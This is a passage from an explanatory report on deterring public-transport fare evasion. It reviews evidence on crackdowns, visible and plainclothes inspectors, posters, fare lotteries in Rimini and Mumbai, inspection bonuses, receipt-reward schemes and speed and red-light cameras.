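| Random throughout, announced | 39% | +11.6 points | €1.18 |
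| Two six-day crackdowns, announced | 49% | +21.4 points | €1.10 |

Unannounced random checks did better than any plan that relied on crackdowns alone. Plans that combined a crackdown with random checks did about as well as random checks throughout. The estimates for the two unannounced short crackdowns and the late long crackdown are significant only at the 10% level, as can be expected with 31 to 38 people in each group.

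The estimated differences do not match the gaps between the raw evasion rates, partly because the group with random checks happened to contain the most real-life fare dodgers. The estimates also hold constant the number of checks on the days just before, which removes much of a crackdown's deterrent effect and makes long crackdowns look somewhat worse than they were overall. Comparing revenue avoids this problem, and all the plans without unannounced random checks brought in significantly less revenue.

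Crackdowns reduced evasion while they lasted. Each additional consecutive day of checks lowered the probability of evasion by about six percentage points on average. After four days evasion had fallen by about half, and after 11 it had almost disappeared. When the checks stopped, evasion rose above its level before the crackdown. Participants may have worked out that the checks were over, or felt that a run of honest days entitled them to cheat. Dai and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

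Participants were also 18.5 percentage points more likely to evade the day after a fine. Dai and colleagues suggest that some wanted to win back the money. An earlier laboratory study of tax audits, which they cite, supports a different explanation, that people misjudge the chance of another audit so soon. Part of the difference probably arises because only people who evaded yesterday can have been fined yesterday, while the comparison includes people who hardly ever evaded. The figure is therefore weak evidence that fines increase evasion.

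People who evaded fares in real life also did so more often in the game, which makes the results more relevant to actual trams and buses. Dai and colleagues counted someone as a fare dodger if they came from the fines office, could not show a validated ticket, or admitted to travelling without one on at least one trip in ten. Among fare dodgers, the two announced crackdowns raised evasion by an estimated 28 points compared with random checks. Among the other participants, the pattern of checks made almost no difference.

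The design did favour random checks in one respect, because a rate of 20% is well above the break-even probability and made evasion unprofitable every day. Suppose passengers knew there would be only six checks in 60 days, a rate of 10%. Spread over the whole period, these would not deter a risk-neutral passenger. If the operator announced that all six would fall at random within a particular 40 days, the chance of a check on those days would be 15%, and everyone would pay on two-thirds of days instead of none. Some of the economic models that Dai and colleagues cite recommend concentrating checks, and announcing it, in cases like this.

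The game also fixed the number of checks however many people evaded, so it left out the time inspectors spend writing fines. Boyd's argument that a crackdown can lower evasion on a line and keep it low afterwards depends on that time. In their 2024 review, Barabino and colleagues found no controlled field experiment that compared concentrated with random checks. Until there is one, an operator that wants to try a crackdown would be wise to keep some random checks going afterwards.

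### Warning passengers

In the Lyon game, announcing each check cut revenue by about a third when checks were random. Participants knew when they would not be checked, so they bought fewer tickets overall. They also paid few fines, because most of them bought a ticket when they knew a check was coming.

Yet many participants also paid when they knew there would be no check. In the group with announced random checks, evasion averaged 39% over 60 days, 48 of which had no checks. Even if nobody evaded on the other 12 days, participants bought a ticket on about half of the days without checks. Some were presumably honest, but others may have paid because researchers would see their choices.

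Staff on the spot can greatly overestimate how well warnings work because they see passengers buy tickets in response. In Calgary, according to Barabino and colleagues, an announcement two stops before a check led 70 passengers to buy a ticket right away. This brings in fares, but passengers who can count on a warning have no reason to buy a ticket until they hear one. San Diego's former rule of letting passengers buy a ticket when caught had the same weakness.

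Passengers can also warn one another. Barabino and colleagues describe online groups in Brussels whose members report where inspectors are. These reports make unannounced checks more like announced ones, at least for members, and uniforms presumably make inspectors easier to report.

An announcement reveals less if it gives only the total amount of checking or a small part of the schedule. TCL announced the date and two stations of a March 2026 operation in which volunteers and inspection teams would explain the rules. An evader could buy a ticket at those stations that day, but learned nothing about where inspectors would be for the rest of the month. TCL described the operation as mainly educational, so catching few people would not make it a failure.

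Boyd's ideas for deceiving passengers include announcing checks that may never happen and putting actors in inspectors' uniforms. These tricks could work briefly, but passengers who discovered them might doubt real inspectors too. A public operator would also have to justify deceiving passengers while asking them to be honest.

### Watching eyes and other people's honesty

Posters can remind passengers of checks when no inspector is there. A Melbourne campaign used life-size pictures of inspectors, and Barabino and colleagues describe it as a success. Posters of watching eyes rely on the more general idea that people behave better when they feel observed, even if nobody is looking.

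Ayal, Celse and Hochman (2021), in *Crafting messages to fight dishonesty*, tested posters of eyes at two French railway stations for two weeks. Passengers at one station saw only the eyes, while those at the other also saw a message about how most people behave (a descriptive social norm). The eyes alone had no effect, but inspectors recorded less evasion during ordinary checks when the message was added.

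The researchers also tested the honesty of people at the second station before and after the campaign. Each person rolled a die in private and reported the number, which determined their pay. Nobody could tell whether a particular person was lying, but if a group reported more high numbers than chance would produce, some of its members were lying. After the campaign, the excess of high numbers disappeared.

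The results are promising, but each kind of poster was tested at only one station, so a local difference could explain the gap in evasion. Both stations displayed the eyes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the message would have worked without them. Two weeks is also too short to learn whether passengers would eventually stop noticing the posters.

Telling passengers that most people pay could plausibly work because many may not know it. Transdev (2019), a French transport operator, found that travellers in the Paris region overestimated how many others evaded fares, and it based a campaign on correcting them. In the survey experiment by Celse and Grolleau, people who thought evasion was more common also tended to report stronger intentions to evade. By the same logic, an operator that complains publicly about very high evasion may encourage more of it.

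Dimant et al. (2020) tested messages about norms in an experiment large enough to detect fairly small effects, and the messages did not make people more honest. Some participants misremembered what they had read in a way that excused cheating, and these people cheated more. A train station differs from the experiment in many ways, but the result makes it harder to assume that the French posters would work elsewhere.

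### When should passengers see the inspectors?

Suppose six inspection teams each ride a different tram in a fleet of 100. The fare is €2 and the penalty €80, so risk-neutral passengers pay if they think the chance of a check is above 2.5%. They can look around before deciding whether to buy a ticket on their phones. If all six teams wear uniforms, everyone on those six trams pays, while passengers on the other 94 see no inspector and evade.

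If three of the teams change into plain clothes, a tram with no uniformed team has a 3 in 97 (3.1%) chance of carrying a hidden one, so passengers pay on all 100 trams. Putting all six teams in plain clothes would also work, but only if passengers knew how many teams there were. Someone who has never noticed a check may put the chance at 1% and evade. Seeing uniformed teams can correct that belief, while the hidden teams make it risky to evade on trams with no visible inspectors.

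Visible checks therefore help when they make passengers think an inspection is more likely, without showing them where there is no inspector. Publishing a monthly total of checks would also do this, but given Celse and Grolleau's results, meeting an inspector now and then may be more persuasive than reading a figure.

An operator with very few inspectors may do better to put them all in uniform. If only two plainclothes teams work the 100 trams, each passenger has a 2% chance of being checked, and passengers who know this evade on every tram. Two uniformed teams would at least persuade the passengers on their own trams to pay.

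Uniforms can also make passengers feel safer, as Zurich's evening attendants were meant to. A uniform may therefore be worth wearing on a late train even where plain clothes would catch more evaders. But Barabino and colleagues report that uniforms can provoke aggression from people who object to fares on principle.

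## Can rewards make honest payment pay?

Inspectors, whether in uniform or plain clothes, deter evasion through the threat of a fine. An operator can also make paying more attractive with a discount, a bonus for passengers who show a valid ticket, or a lottery that only ticket holders can win. In the break-even formula, a reward worth *r* works like cutting the fare *t* by *r*, so a risk-neutral passenger pays when the chance of being caught is above (*t* − *r*)/*F*.

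### Rewarding people who already pay

Most of the money goes to people who would have paid anyway. Suppose 80 passengers in 100 pay a €2 fare, and a reward persuades five more to do so. The five bring in €10, but the operator has to reward all 85, so it gains only if the reward costs less than €10/85, or about 12 cents each. If the paying share rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁, the condition is

*r* < *t*(*s*₁ − *s*₀)/*s*₁

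| Share paying before | Share paying after | Most the operator can spend per payer, €2 fare |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 18 cents |
| 80% | 81% | 2.5 cents |
| 80% | 85% | 12 cents |
| 80% | 90% | 22 cents |
| 95% | 97% | 4 cents |

The limit is lower for an operator that keeps its fines, because it loses fine revenue when an evader starts paying fares. If inspectors check 1% of passengers and half of evaders pay the €80 penalty, each evader brings in an average of 40 cents a trip. Persuading one to pay the fare adds only €1.60, and the limit for a rise from 80% to 85% drops to about 9 cents.

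A 12-cent discount, 6% of the fare, is unlikely to persuade five more passengers in 100 to pay. If lower fares reduced evasion as much as higher fares increased it in Santiago, a cut of that size would lower evasion by only about 1.2 percentage points. The operator would spend almost €10 per 100 passengers to gain €2.40.

Extra checks can change the same comparison for far less money. If half of penalties are paid, checking another 0.3% of passengers makes evading 12 cents more expensive on average. At €2.50 a check, this costs the operator less than one cent per passenger, while the discount costs about ten. The discount costs more because the operator pays for it on every ticket sold, but pays for the threat of a check only when it carries one out.

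### Why hold a lottery?

A lottery concentrates the same money in a few large prizes. At 12 cents per payer, the operator could give €500 to about one ticket holder in 4,200. Passengers who enjoy gambling, or who overestimate small chances, may value that chance more than 12 cents off the fare. The operator may also save money if some winners never collect.

Fabbri, Barbieri and Bigoni (2019), in *Ride Your Luck!*, tested a lottery on city buses in Rimini, Italy. In the *On-line Appendix of the Article Ride Your Luck!*, they give another reason for using a lottery. In their model, passengers differ only in their taste for risk. Those who dislike risk buy tickets for fear of the fine, and those who like it evade, so a prize draw should appeal most to the evaders.

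In their numerical example, 1,000 passengers face a €2 fare, an €80 fine and a one-in-1,000 chance of being caught if they evade. Without a lottery, 960 pay and 40 evade. The operator then holds a lottery for one €80 prize among those who pay. All 40 evaders start paying, and their €80 in fares covers the prize.

The example works only if people have extreme tastes. The 40 evaders expect to lose only 8 cents in fines if they don't buy a ticket, so a lottery entry worth 8 cents on average has to feel worth almost €2 to them. The other 960 have to dislike risk so much that they pay €2 to avoid the same expected loss. A lottery is more likely to work on passengers who were already close to buying a ticket.

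### Six prizes in Rimini

Start Romagna, the public company that runs Rimini's buses, estimated that 30% to 50% of its passengers travelled without paying in 2013. A single ticket cost €1.00 to €1.20 in advance or €2.00 from a machine on board. Inspectors checked tickets at random, and the fine was €65 if paid within five days, €80 within 60 days and €240 after that. The company failed to collect about 35% of its fines, partly because some offenders were destitute or lived abroad.

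Fabbri and colleagues randomly chose 54 of the company's 299 buses in the city. From 15 November to 15 December 2014, anyone who bought a ticket from the machine on one of these buses entered a lottery. Each of the three draws had two €500 prizes, paid in supermarket vouchers because Italian law did not allow the company to give cash.

The posters were visible only from inside the bus, so passengers waiting at a stop could not tell which buses had the lottery. The posters described the lottery as a promotion and did not mention research, because people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching.

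Fabbri and colleagues counted the tickets sold on each bus in each hour it ran, from the month before the lottery to the month after it. They compared the change in sales on lottery buses with the change on other buses. This difference-in-differences method removes changes that affect both groups equally, such as the fall in sales as winter approached.

The lottery raised on-board sales by an estimated 0.064 tickets per bus-hour, or only about one extra ticket in every 16 hours of service. That is about 30% of the average of 0.208. The estimated rise was 18% in hours when a bus sold or stamped at least one ticket, and 16% to 17% in models designed for count data.

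Fabbri and colleagues calculated that this came to 1,396 extra tickets over the month, worth €2,792, slightly less than the €3,000 in prizes. In a working paper with the same title, Fabbri, Barbieri and Bigoni (2016) had reported that the extra revenue exceeded the cost of the prizes.

Even the later figure probably overstates the gain. It comes from multiplying the rise per bus-hour by 21,807 bus-hours, about a third of the 64,714 in the entire three-month sample. That count therefore seems to include buses that had no lottery. If lottery buses accounted for half of those hours, the extra revenue was only about €1,400.

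Four of the six winners never claimed their prizes. Winners had to keep the ticket until the draw, look up the number and collect the voucher in person. The unclaimed prizes went to a local charity, so the company saved nothing. Fabbri and colleagues call the lottery cost-effective because the extra revenue exceeded the €1,000 that winners claimed, but that figure excludes the prizes given to charity. A machine that showed at purchase whether a ticket had won would make prizes easier to claim, and might also persuade more people to buy tickets.

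### Did fewer people evade?

An extra on-board ticket does not necessarily mean one fewer evader, because the buyer may have switched from an advance ticket to enter the lottery. Fabbri and colleagues therefore also counted the advance tickets that passengers stamped on each bus. They found no significant change overall, but the estimate ranges from a fall of about 0.16 tickets per bus-hour to a rise of about 0.10, so stamped advance tickets could have fallen enough to offset the whole increase in on-board sales.

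It is doubtful that many people switched. A passenger who wanted to gamble could put the extra 80 cents to €1 towards a scratch card, which would offer better average winnings and pay out at once. Those who did switch still earned the company more, because they paid the higher price.

On suburban routes, which mostly carry commuters, the number of advance tickets fell by 20% to 28%. Fabbri and colleagues interpret this as passengers switching to on-board tickets, but the fall was about 0.3 tickets per bus-hour, more than four times the rise in on-board sales. Some passengers may have stopped stamping their advance tickets because they resented a lottery that rewarded people who boarded without one. The fall may also be partly due to chance, since the estimate for the full sample was only marginally significant.

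Ticket sales also stayed puzzlingly high after the lottery ended. In the following month, lottery buses sold an estimated 0.053 more tickets per bus-hour than expected, almost as large an increase as during the draws. Passengers may have formed a habit of buying tickets, but one month is a short time to do so, especially for occasional passengers. The two groups of buses may also have differed in some other way, since the lottery buses were already selling more on-board tickets before the lottery began. In other versions of the analysis, the increase after the lottery was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

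The experiment could not measure evasion directly. Ticket sales do not show how many people were on board or how many held passes, and Start Romagna did not count the passengers its inspectors found with valid tickets. The number of fines hardly changed, which could mean that evasion hardly changed or that inspectors checked more people. Some passengers may also have bought tickets because they took the posters as a sign of stricter enforcement, although the posters did not mention any.

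The Rimini results are good evidence that a lottery can slightly increase on-board ticket sales. They are much weaker evidence that a lottery can reduce evasion, and they give little reason to expect it to make a profit.

### Lucky Yatra in Mumbai

Central Railway, which runs part of Mumbai's suburban network, tried prizes on a far larger system in 2025. *Follow Rules, Win Big!* (Mishra, 2025) reports that the railway's "Lucky Yatra" (lucky journey) scheme offered one passenger ₹10,000 (about $115) every day and another ₹50,000 every week. Knocksense's *Lucky Yatri Yojana* reports that pass holders could also win and that an advertising company, FCB Interface, paid for the eight-week scheme. About 4 million people used the trains each day, nearly 20% of them without a ticket, and inspectors issued 4,000 to 5,000 fines a day.

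With eight prizes a week among 3.2 million paying passengers a day, each passenger had a chance of about one in 2.8 million of winning on any given day, worth an average of half a paisa (₹0.005). Inspectors caught about 0.6% of evaders a day, so at a minimum fine of ₹250, each evader already faced an average loss of about ₹1.40 a day, more than 200 times the value of the chance at a prize.

Entering also took effort. Passengers had to upload a photo of their ticket to a website and confirm their identity with a code, according to Storyboard18's *Cannes Lions Grand Prix winner 'Lucky Yatra' fails to deliver* (2025). Only three people came forward to claim a prize. LatestLY's *Indian Railways Lucky Yatra Yojana Wins Cannes Lions Grand Prix* (2025) reports that officials saw no significant rise in ticket sales from the previous year. The head of a commuter association said her group had not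 heard of the scheme until it was over.

The campaign nevertheless won one of the advertising industry's highest awards at Cannes that June. Ads of the World's *Lucky Yatra (case study)*, which credits the agency FCB India but came from a third party, gives a very different account of the campaign's results.

| | Advertising case study | Railway officials and news reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket sales | Up 34% | No significant rise |
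| Winners | 416 in a year | Three claimants |
| Prize money | $1.4 million | About $11,000 for eight weeks, calculated from the announced prizes |

The case study appeared in June 2025, three months after the launch, so nobody could have counted a year's winners. Eight prizes a week for 52 weeks comes to exactly 416, which suggests that someone calculated the number from the announced prizes. The case study also describes a nationwide draw, but Central Railway held its scheme in Mumbai. Marketing coverage also made the original problem look larger. Famous Campaigns' *How Indian Railways turned ticket evaders into lottery contestants* (2025) states that 41% of passengers do not pay, about twice the share in the launch reports.

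In Bose's *‘Sham’, ‘scam’* (2025), several people in the marketing industry accuse the agency, FCB, of designing the campaign for awards juries rather than commuters. FCB did not respond to her request for comment.

The officials' comparison with the previous year is crude, since other changes could have hidden a small effect. Even a tiny effect would have covered the prizes, which cost about ₹17,000 a day. If an average ticket brought in ₹10, a figure chosen for illustration, 1,700 extra tickets a day would have been enough. That is 0.2% of the daily evaders, too few to notice in total sales. Lucky Yatra did not solve Mumbai's evasion problem, but the sales figures cannot show whether it would have paid for itself.

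Central Railway later relied more on fines. The Hindi news outlet Pratahkal (2026) reports that the railway raised the minimum fine from ₹250 to ₹500 and collected about ₹1.4 billion from over 1.8 million cases between April and August 2026. Like the Swiss register, these totals do not show whether a smaller share of passengers now evades fares.

### A bonus for passing a check

According to Knocksense, the Mumbai plan was for ticket checkers to pick the winners at stations. When rewards are linked to checks, every honest passenger an inspector meets may cost the operator money. A draw by ticket number avoids this problem.

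The inspection game shows why this matters. Suppose the operator gives a bonus *B* to every passenger who shows a valid ticket at a check. A check still costs *k* and brings in *F* from an evader, but it now also costs *B* when the passenger has paid. The operator is indifferent between checking and not checking when *eF* = *k* + (1 − *e*)*B*, so the equilibrium evasion rate is

*e* = (*k* + *B*)/(*F* + *B*)

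With a €1 check, an €80 fine and no bonus, 1.25% of trips go unpaid, as before. A €5 bonus raises this to 6/85, or 7.1%, because checking an honest passenger now costs €6 instead of €1, so checks are worthwhile only when many more people evade.

The result reverses if the operator commits to an inspection rate. At a fixed rate of 2.4%, evading a €2 fare costs €1.92 on average, so without a bonus a risk-neutral passenger evades. The €5 bonus lowers the average cost of paying to €1.88, so she buys a ticket. An operator that offers bonuses therefore has to protect its inspection budget from managers who might cut it because of the cost of each check.

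*Inducing Good Behaviour*, by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, compared bonuses with fines in a laboratory version of the game. Workers chose between high and low effort, and employers could inspect them. Fines made workers try harder, but bonuses did not. Employers and workers together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses, although workers earned less than they did without fines.

The experiment supports fines over bonuses when the inspector also pays the reward. It did not test a lottery like Rimini's, in which the prizes cost the same no matter how many passengers are checked. Maximizing joint earnings is also a different goal from maximizing fare revenue, since an operator may accept lower joint earnings if more of the money pays for buses.

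### When taxpayers can win prizes

Tax authorities have tried rewards too, with mixed results. In a 1992 laboratory experiment described by Fabbri and colleagues, James Alm and two co-authors found that a mix of random rewards and random penalties brought in the most tax after costs. Benno Torgler later found in a field experiment that prizes also increased tax compliance, but he studied a small number of people in one Costa Rican village.

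In Germany, Nadja Dwenger and three co-authors offered lottery prizes to people who owed a church tax that was legally compulsory but never enforced. The prizes did not raise revenue. People who had been paying the tax paid more, but those who had been evading it evaded more. Dwenger and her co-authors suggest that the lottery made honest people feel better about paying but made the tax seem less compulsory to evaders, an example of crowding out.

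This pattern would be worse for a bus company. A taxpayer can declare more income or give more, but a passenger with a valid ticket has already paid the whole fare. If a prize draw affected passengers in the same way, the company would lose money from evaders and gain nothing from payers to offset it.

The church tax also had no working penalty, whereas Alm's experiment and the Rimini buses combined rewards with a real risk of a fine. A lottery may work better as an addition to enforcement than as a substitute for it. Consistent with this, a study of voter registration, also cited by Fabbri and colleagues, found that reminding people of the possible penalty increased registration, while offering a small lottery prize did not. But these settings differ in too many other ways to show that enforcement explains the results.

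### Paying customers to ask for receipts

São Paulo's state government used rewards to stop shops evading tax. A shop that sells something without a receipt can hide the sale and keep the tax. Since October 2007, customers have been able to add their identity number to a receipt, which the shop must report to the tax authority. The Dish's *Getting Customers To Do The IRS's Job* (2014) describes the rewards as a rebate of about 30% of the tax on a customer's purchases and a lottery entry for every $50 of receipts. Customers can check online whether a shop has reported their receipts, and complain if it has not.

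Naritomi notes in *Incentivizing consumers against tax evasion* that a shop could respond by offering a discount to customers who go without a receipt. Suppose the tax on a purchase is R$10. Without the programme, the shop might offer R$2 off and keep the other R$8. If a receipt earns the customer a R$3 rebate, the shop has to offer more than R$3, and more still if she also values the lottery entry. The entry costs the government only its average payout, but the shop has to match what the customer thinks it is worth.

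Naritomi (2019), in *Consumers as Tax Auditors*, found that the programme raised the sales firms reported by at least 21% over four years. Firms also reported higher expenses, which reduced their tax, but tax revenue, net of rewards, still rose by 9.3%. Naritomi's 2018 working paper of the same name reports that after a first customer complaint, firms issued 7% more receipts and reported 3% more revenue.

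The programme probably made money only because many purchases earned no rebate. If every customer had claimed 30% of the tax, a 21% rise in reported sales would have left the state with about 15% less than before, since 1.21 × 0.7 is 0.85. The cost condition for fares applies here too, but it was easier to meet because some customers did not give their number.

Receipt lotteries do not always fix low tax compliance. Rwanda introduced one in 2015, yet compliance with its value-added tax remained low, according to IGC's *Strengthening consumers’ participation in VAT compliance strategies in Rwanda*. The lottery may still have helped, since compliance might have been even lower without it.

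São Paulo's success in rewarding shoppers for receipts would be hard to repeat on trams, because a receipt is evidence against the shop, while a passenger's ticket doesn't show whether other passengers paid. The closest match is a bus on which the conductor can pocket the fare. There, a prize could encourage passengers to ask for tickets, which would create a record of their payments.

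## What do traffic cameras show about automatic detection?

Speed cameras record every passing car automatically, whereas São Paulo had to pay shoppers to create a record of each sale. Roads are therefore a good place to study what happens when detection is almost certain.

Unlike a ticket inspector, a traffic camera records every driver who passes, and the authority applies the same speed threshold to all of them. The number plate identifies the owner, so researchers can follow one car for years and count its legal trips as well as its offences. Most of these systems automate only the detection, and a person checks the case before a penalty goes out.

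### From a photograph to a paid fine

Říčany, a commuter town just outside Prague, put cameras on five roads in 2014. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2019) describes how the cameras work. One at each end of a stretch of several hundred metres records a car's number plate and the time, and the system calculates the car's average speed between them. The table lists the steps that follow, with ways offenders in Říčany or other cities escape a penalty.

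| Step | What happens in Říčany | How an offender can escape |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Cameras read the plate and time the car | A covered or false plate |
| Threshold | The system picks out cars at least 14 km/h over the limit | Speeding by less than that |
| Checking | A police officer verifies the case | A photograph too poor to use |
| Sending | Town staff send a ticket to the car's owner | Some foreign plates; delays when staff fall behind |
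| Informing the driver | The owner passes on the news | A company pays and says nothing |
| Payment | The owner has 15 days to pay | Not paying, at the risk of a larger penalty |

The speed threshold for issuing tickets excludes far more offences than any technical fault does. About 13.5% of rides in Říčany broke the speed limit, but only 0.3% led to a ticket, or roughly one in 45 of those above the limit. About 80% of ticketed owners paid straight away.

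In other cities, more of the violations that cameras detect go unpunished. Ferro (2026), in *Behavioral responses to fines*, found that exceeding the threshold in Bogotá raised the chance of a ticket by only about 27 percentage points, mainly because the photographs were often too unclear for a police officer to approve. Three researchers who studied New York's cameras report in Vital City that drivers there increasingly hide their plates to avoid tickets.

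### What drivers learn from a ticket

Comparing a driver's speed before and after a ticket would exaggerate the ticket's effect. People get tickets for unusually fast drives, and most would have driven more slowly next time anyway.

Dušek and Traxler avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity, a method that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. Drivers going 13.9 and 14.1 km/h over the limit are probably much alike, but only the faster one gets a ticket. The police had never published the threshold, and cars did not cluster below it, so drivers were apparently not trying to stay just under it. The data covered 26 million rides by more than 1.2 million cars between 2014 and 2018. Dušek and Traxler took each car's highest speed over four months, then tracked the car for another four months, starting when a ticket for that ride could have arrived.

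A ticket reduced the share of rides above the speed limit by 9.5 percentage points, or about a third. The share fast enough for another ticket fell by 70%, from 0.7% to 0.2%. Average speed fell by only 1.5 km/h, since most rides were already within the limit.

The researchers checked the result with an event study, which follows the same cars before and after the ticket arrives. They left out the ride that triggered the ticket, because including it would have brought back the original problem. Before the ticket, 27% of the remaining rides were above the limit. That share fell by 7 percentage points in the first week and settled about 10 points below its old level. Cars that used these roads regularly showed no sign of relapse two years later, although speeding was also falling across the town, which could hide a small relapse.

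A penalty can change behaviour by making the next offence more expensive, as the rising surcharges on Swiss trains do. In Říčany, fines do not rise with repeat offences, insurers are not told about them, and drivers keep their licences. The lower fine, 900 koruna (about $39), is also too small to affect most household budgets. A driver who already knew the chance of a ticket and its price would have no reason to slow down after paying, so drivers who do slow down have probably learned something about the risk. A lasting sense of guilt could also slow them down, and speed data cannot rule that out.

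The pattern of speeds gives a clue to what they learn. In Dušek and Traxler's model, a driver chooses the speed *s* that maximises

*v*(*s*) − *p*(*s*) × *f*(*s*)

Here *v*(*s*) is the value of driving at speed *s*, *p*(*s*) is the driver's estimate of the chance of a ticket at that speed, and *f*(*s*) is the fine. The driver speeds up until another km/h adds as much to the expected fine as to the value of the ride. In reality, the expected fine is zero up to 14 km/h over the limit and then jumps to almost the full amount, so a driver in a hurry who knew this would drive at 13 km/h over.

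After drivers got a ticket, the number of rides between 7 and 14 km/h over the limit fell by roughly half, about as much as the number between 14 and 21 over, and most of these rides moved to just below the speed limit. If many drivers had instead searched for the secret threshold, for example by trying 15 over after a ticket at 18 and then 12 after another ticket, rides would have clustered just below the threshold. Drivers seem to conclude from one ticket that any speeding is risky, so a secret threshold also deters offences that the town never punishes.

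About 17.5% of ticketed cars got a second ticket, and their drivers slowed down about 20% less after it than drivers typically did after a first. Drivers of company-owned cars responded more slowly in the first few weeks, perhaps because the letter took time to reach them.

Ticketed drivers also slowed down on other roads with cameras. Their speeding fell by 29% where they had been caught and by 32% at the other sites. Dušek and Traxler also timed cars on a 1,080-metre stretch between two monitored zones and found no sign that ticketed drivers sped up there to recover lost time. This test is weaker because few cars made the trip and a traffic light on the way made their times vary.

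Cars behind a ticketed car slowed down too. In lines of three, a ticket for the first car reduced speeding by 7.4 percentage points for that car, 5.5 for the second and 5.1 for the third. This happens largely because a driver can't easily go faster than the car in front. Tram passengers don't constrain each other in this way, so fining one passenger probably has less effect on the others.

A ticket from a fixed camera is much better evidence of future risk than a meeting with a travelling inspector, because the camera will still be there tomorrow. In the Lyon bus game, checks were random or came in short crackdowns, so a check on one day was little help in predicting whether there would be one the next. This difference may explain why participants in Lyon evaded more often the day after a fine, which seems to contradict the Říčany results.

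### Does a larger fine deter more?

The fine in Říčany rises from 900 to 1,900 koruna at 23 km/h over the limit. Dušek and Traxler compared cars on either side of this second cutoff and found no statistically significant difference in how much their drivers slowed down. In the event study, the share of rides above the limit fell by about the same amount after either fine.

The size of the fine may have some effect on speeding. The comparison at the higher cutoff used about 16,000 cars, against 225,000 at the lower one, so it could have missed a moderate effect. In light traffic, when drivers had more opportunity to speed, the larger fine was followed by a further 8-point drop in speeding, although this estimate was only weakly significant. *Study shows pronounced learning effect among drivers*, a news item from Traxler's university, the Hertie School, quotes him as saying that the amount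 of the fine is not important for the change in behaviour, which slightly overstates the evidence.

Older evidence on red lights shows a clearer response to the size of the fine. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) examines Israel's 1996 increase in the fine for running a red light from 400 to 1,000 shekels. In a random sample of 21,677 drivers, the average number of red-light tickets per driver fell 31%, from 0.073 in the three and a half years before the announcement to 0.050 in the three and a half years after it. The paper summarises this as an elasticity of about −0.2, meaning that violations fell by about 0.2% for each 1% increase in the fine.

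California raised its fine for running a red light from $104 to $271 in January 1998. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote estimated that the elasticity of violations with respect to the fine was −0.26 in San Francisco and −0.56 in Oxnard, a smaller city. Oxnard had installed its red-light cameras only months before the increase, so drivers there may also have been reacting to the cameras.

The Říčany and red-light findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of deterrence. Israel and California raised the fine for everyone's future offences, so the red-light studies measure general deterrence. In Říčany, drivers on both sides of the higher cutoff faced the same future fines and differed only in what they had just paid, so comparing them measures specific deterrence. A higher fine for the next offence may make drivers more careful, even if they learn about as much from paying 900 koruna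 as from paying 1,900. The Říčany result therefore doesn't show that the town could halve its fines without increasing speeding.

The red-light estimates also have weaknesses. The fine increase applied to all Israeli drivers at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. In California, a ticket could also raise a driver's insurance premiums, and Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote put this increase at $445 in present value. If it is included, the total cost of a ticket rose by only 30%, and the San Francisco elasticity becomes −0.94. They prefer the smaller estimate, which excludes insurance, partly because some drivers could avoid the premium increase by attending a driving course.

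In Israel, younger drivers responded more strongly, with an elasticity of −0.36 for people aged 17 to 30 and −0.16 for older people. Drivers of newer cars responded less than drivers of older ones, which suggests that a fixed fine matters less to people with more money. Drivers with criminal records broke traffic rules more often than others but reacted at least as strongly to the higher fine, which is evidence against the idea that people who commit serious crimes ignore incentives.

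Finland adjusts traffic fines to income. Ferro cites a study by Kaila in which higher fines there reduced reoffending, but only for a short time.

### More detection, at the same fine

Red-light camera studies allow a rough comparison of detection and fines, which transit studies do not. In Fairfax, Virginia, observers first recorded violations on film for several hundred hours without issuing tickets. The city then announced its camera programme in newspapers and on signs at the city limits, but did not mark the intersections that had cameras or change the $50 fine.

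A year later, violations had fallen by 50% at intersections with cameras, relative to intersections in nearby cities without a camera programme. They had also fallen by 34% at Fairfax intersections that had no cameras. Under a similar programme in Oxnard, the relative falls were 39% at intersections with cameras and 49% at those without. Apparently, drivers who did not know where the cameras were became more careful everywhere.

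Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote estimated that the Fairfax cameras raised the average chance that running a red light led to a ticket from 1.1% to 3.6%. This increase, to a little over three times the earlier chance, reduced violations by between a third and a half. In Israel, raising the fine to two and a half times its earlier level reduced them by about a third. They calculated that violations had similar elasticities with respect to the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine, as the break-even formula predicts for risk-neutral people.

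That agreement may be partly luck, because the 3.6% is a citywide average that assumes drivers did not know which intersections had cameras. Anyone who had spotted a camera knew that a ticket there was almost certain. The figures also come from different countries. They are good evidence that both detection and fines matter, but they do not show that a 10% increase in one can replace a 10% increase in the other.

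### Can a fine seem too unfair to work?

Every speeding fine in Bogotá is the same amount, which Ferro puts at about half the monthly minimum wage. The cameras are easy to see, so drivers know where they can speed without getting a ticket. Ferro asked whether a ticket changes behaviour only in front of the cameras or elsewhere too, and used crashes anywhere in the city as a sign of how people drive when nobody is checking.

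As in Říčany, the city fines drivers only above a secret threshold, so Ferro could compare vehicles on either side of it. A ticket reduced a vehicle's chance of being recorded by a camera at 50 to 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone over the next six months by an estimated 17.5 percentage points, from 22.6% among vehicles without a ticket. Ferro found no effect on crashes, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. About 3.6% of the vehicles without a ticket crashed, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 2.4.

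Ferro then divided 67,235 vehicles by resale value, as a rough measure of their owners' wealth.

| Estimated effect of a ticket, in percentage points | Cheaper vehicles | More expensive vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding at 50–60 km/h past a camera | −2.3 (not significant) | −27.6 |
| Any crash in the city | +4.0 | −3.9 |

Ferro interprets a fine as an invitation to drive better, which people accept only if they think the fine is fair. A driver with little money may think it unfair to lose half a month's wages for a small offence, and may then resent the rules and drive worse where there are no cameras. If this is right, a lower fine could deter poorer drivers more than a higher one, contrary to the simple formula.

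The idea is worth testing properly, but these data don't do that. Ferro did not ask drivers what they thought of the fine, and owners of cheap vehicles may differ in other ways, such as by driving for a living or lending the vehicle to relatives. The estimated effects on crashes are also implausibly large. Only 1.5% of the more expensive vehicles without a ticket crashed, so a ticket can't have reduced their crash rate by 3.9 percentage points. Exceeding the threshold raised the chance of a ticket by only 27 percentage points, so the method has to scale up small differences between the groups, which also magnifies chance variation.

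### Does it matter how soon the ticket arrives?

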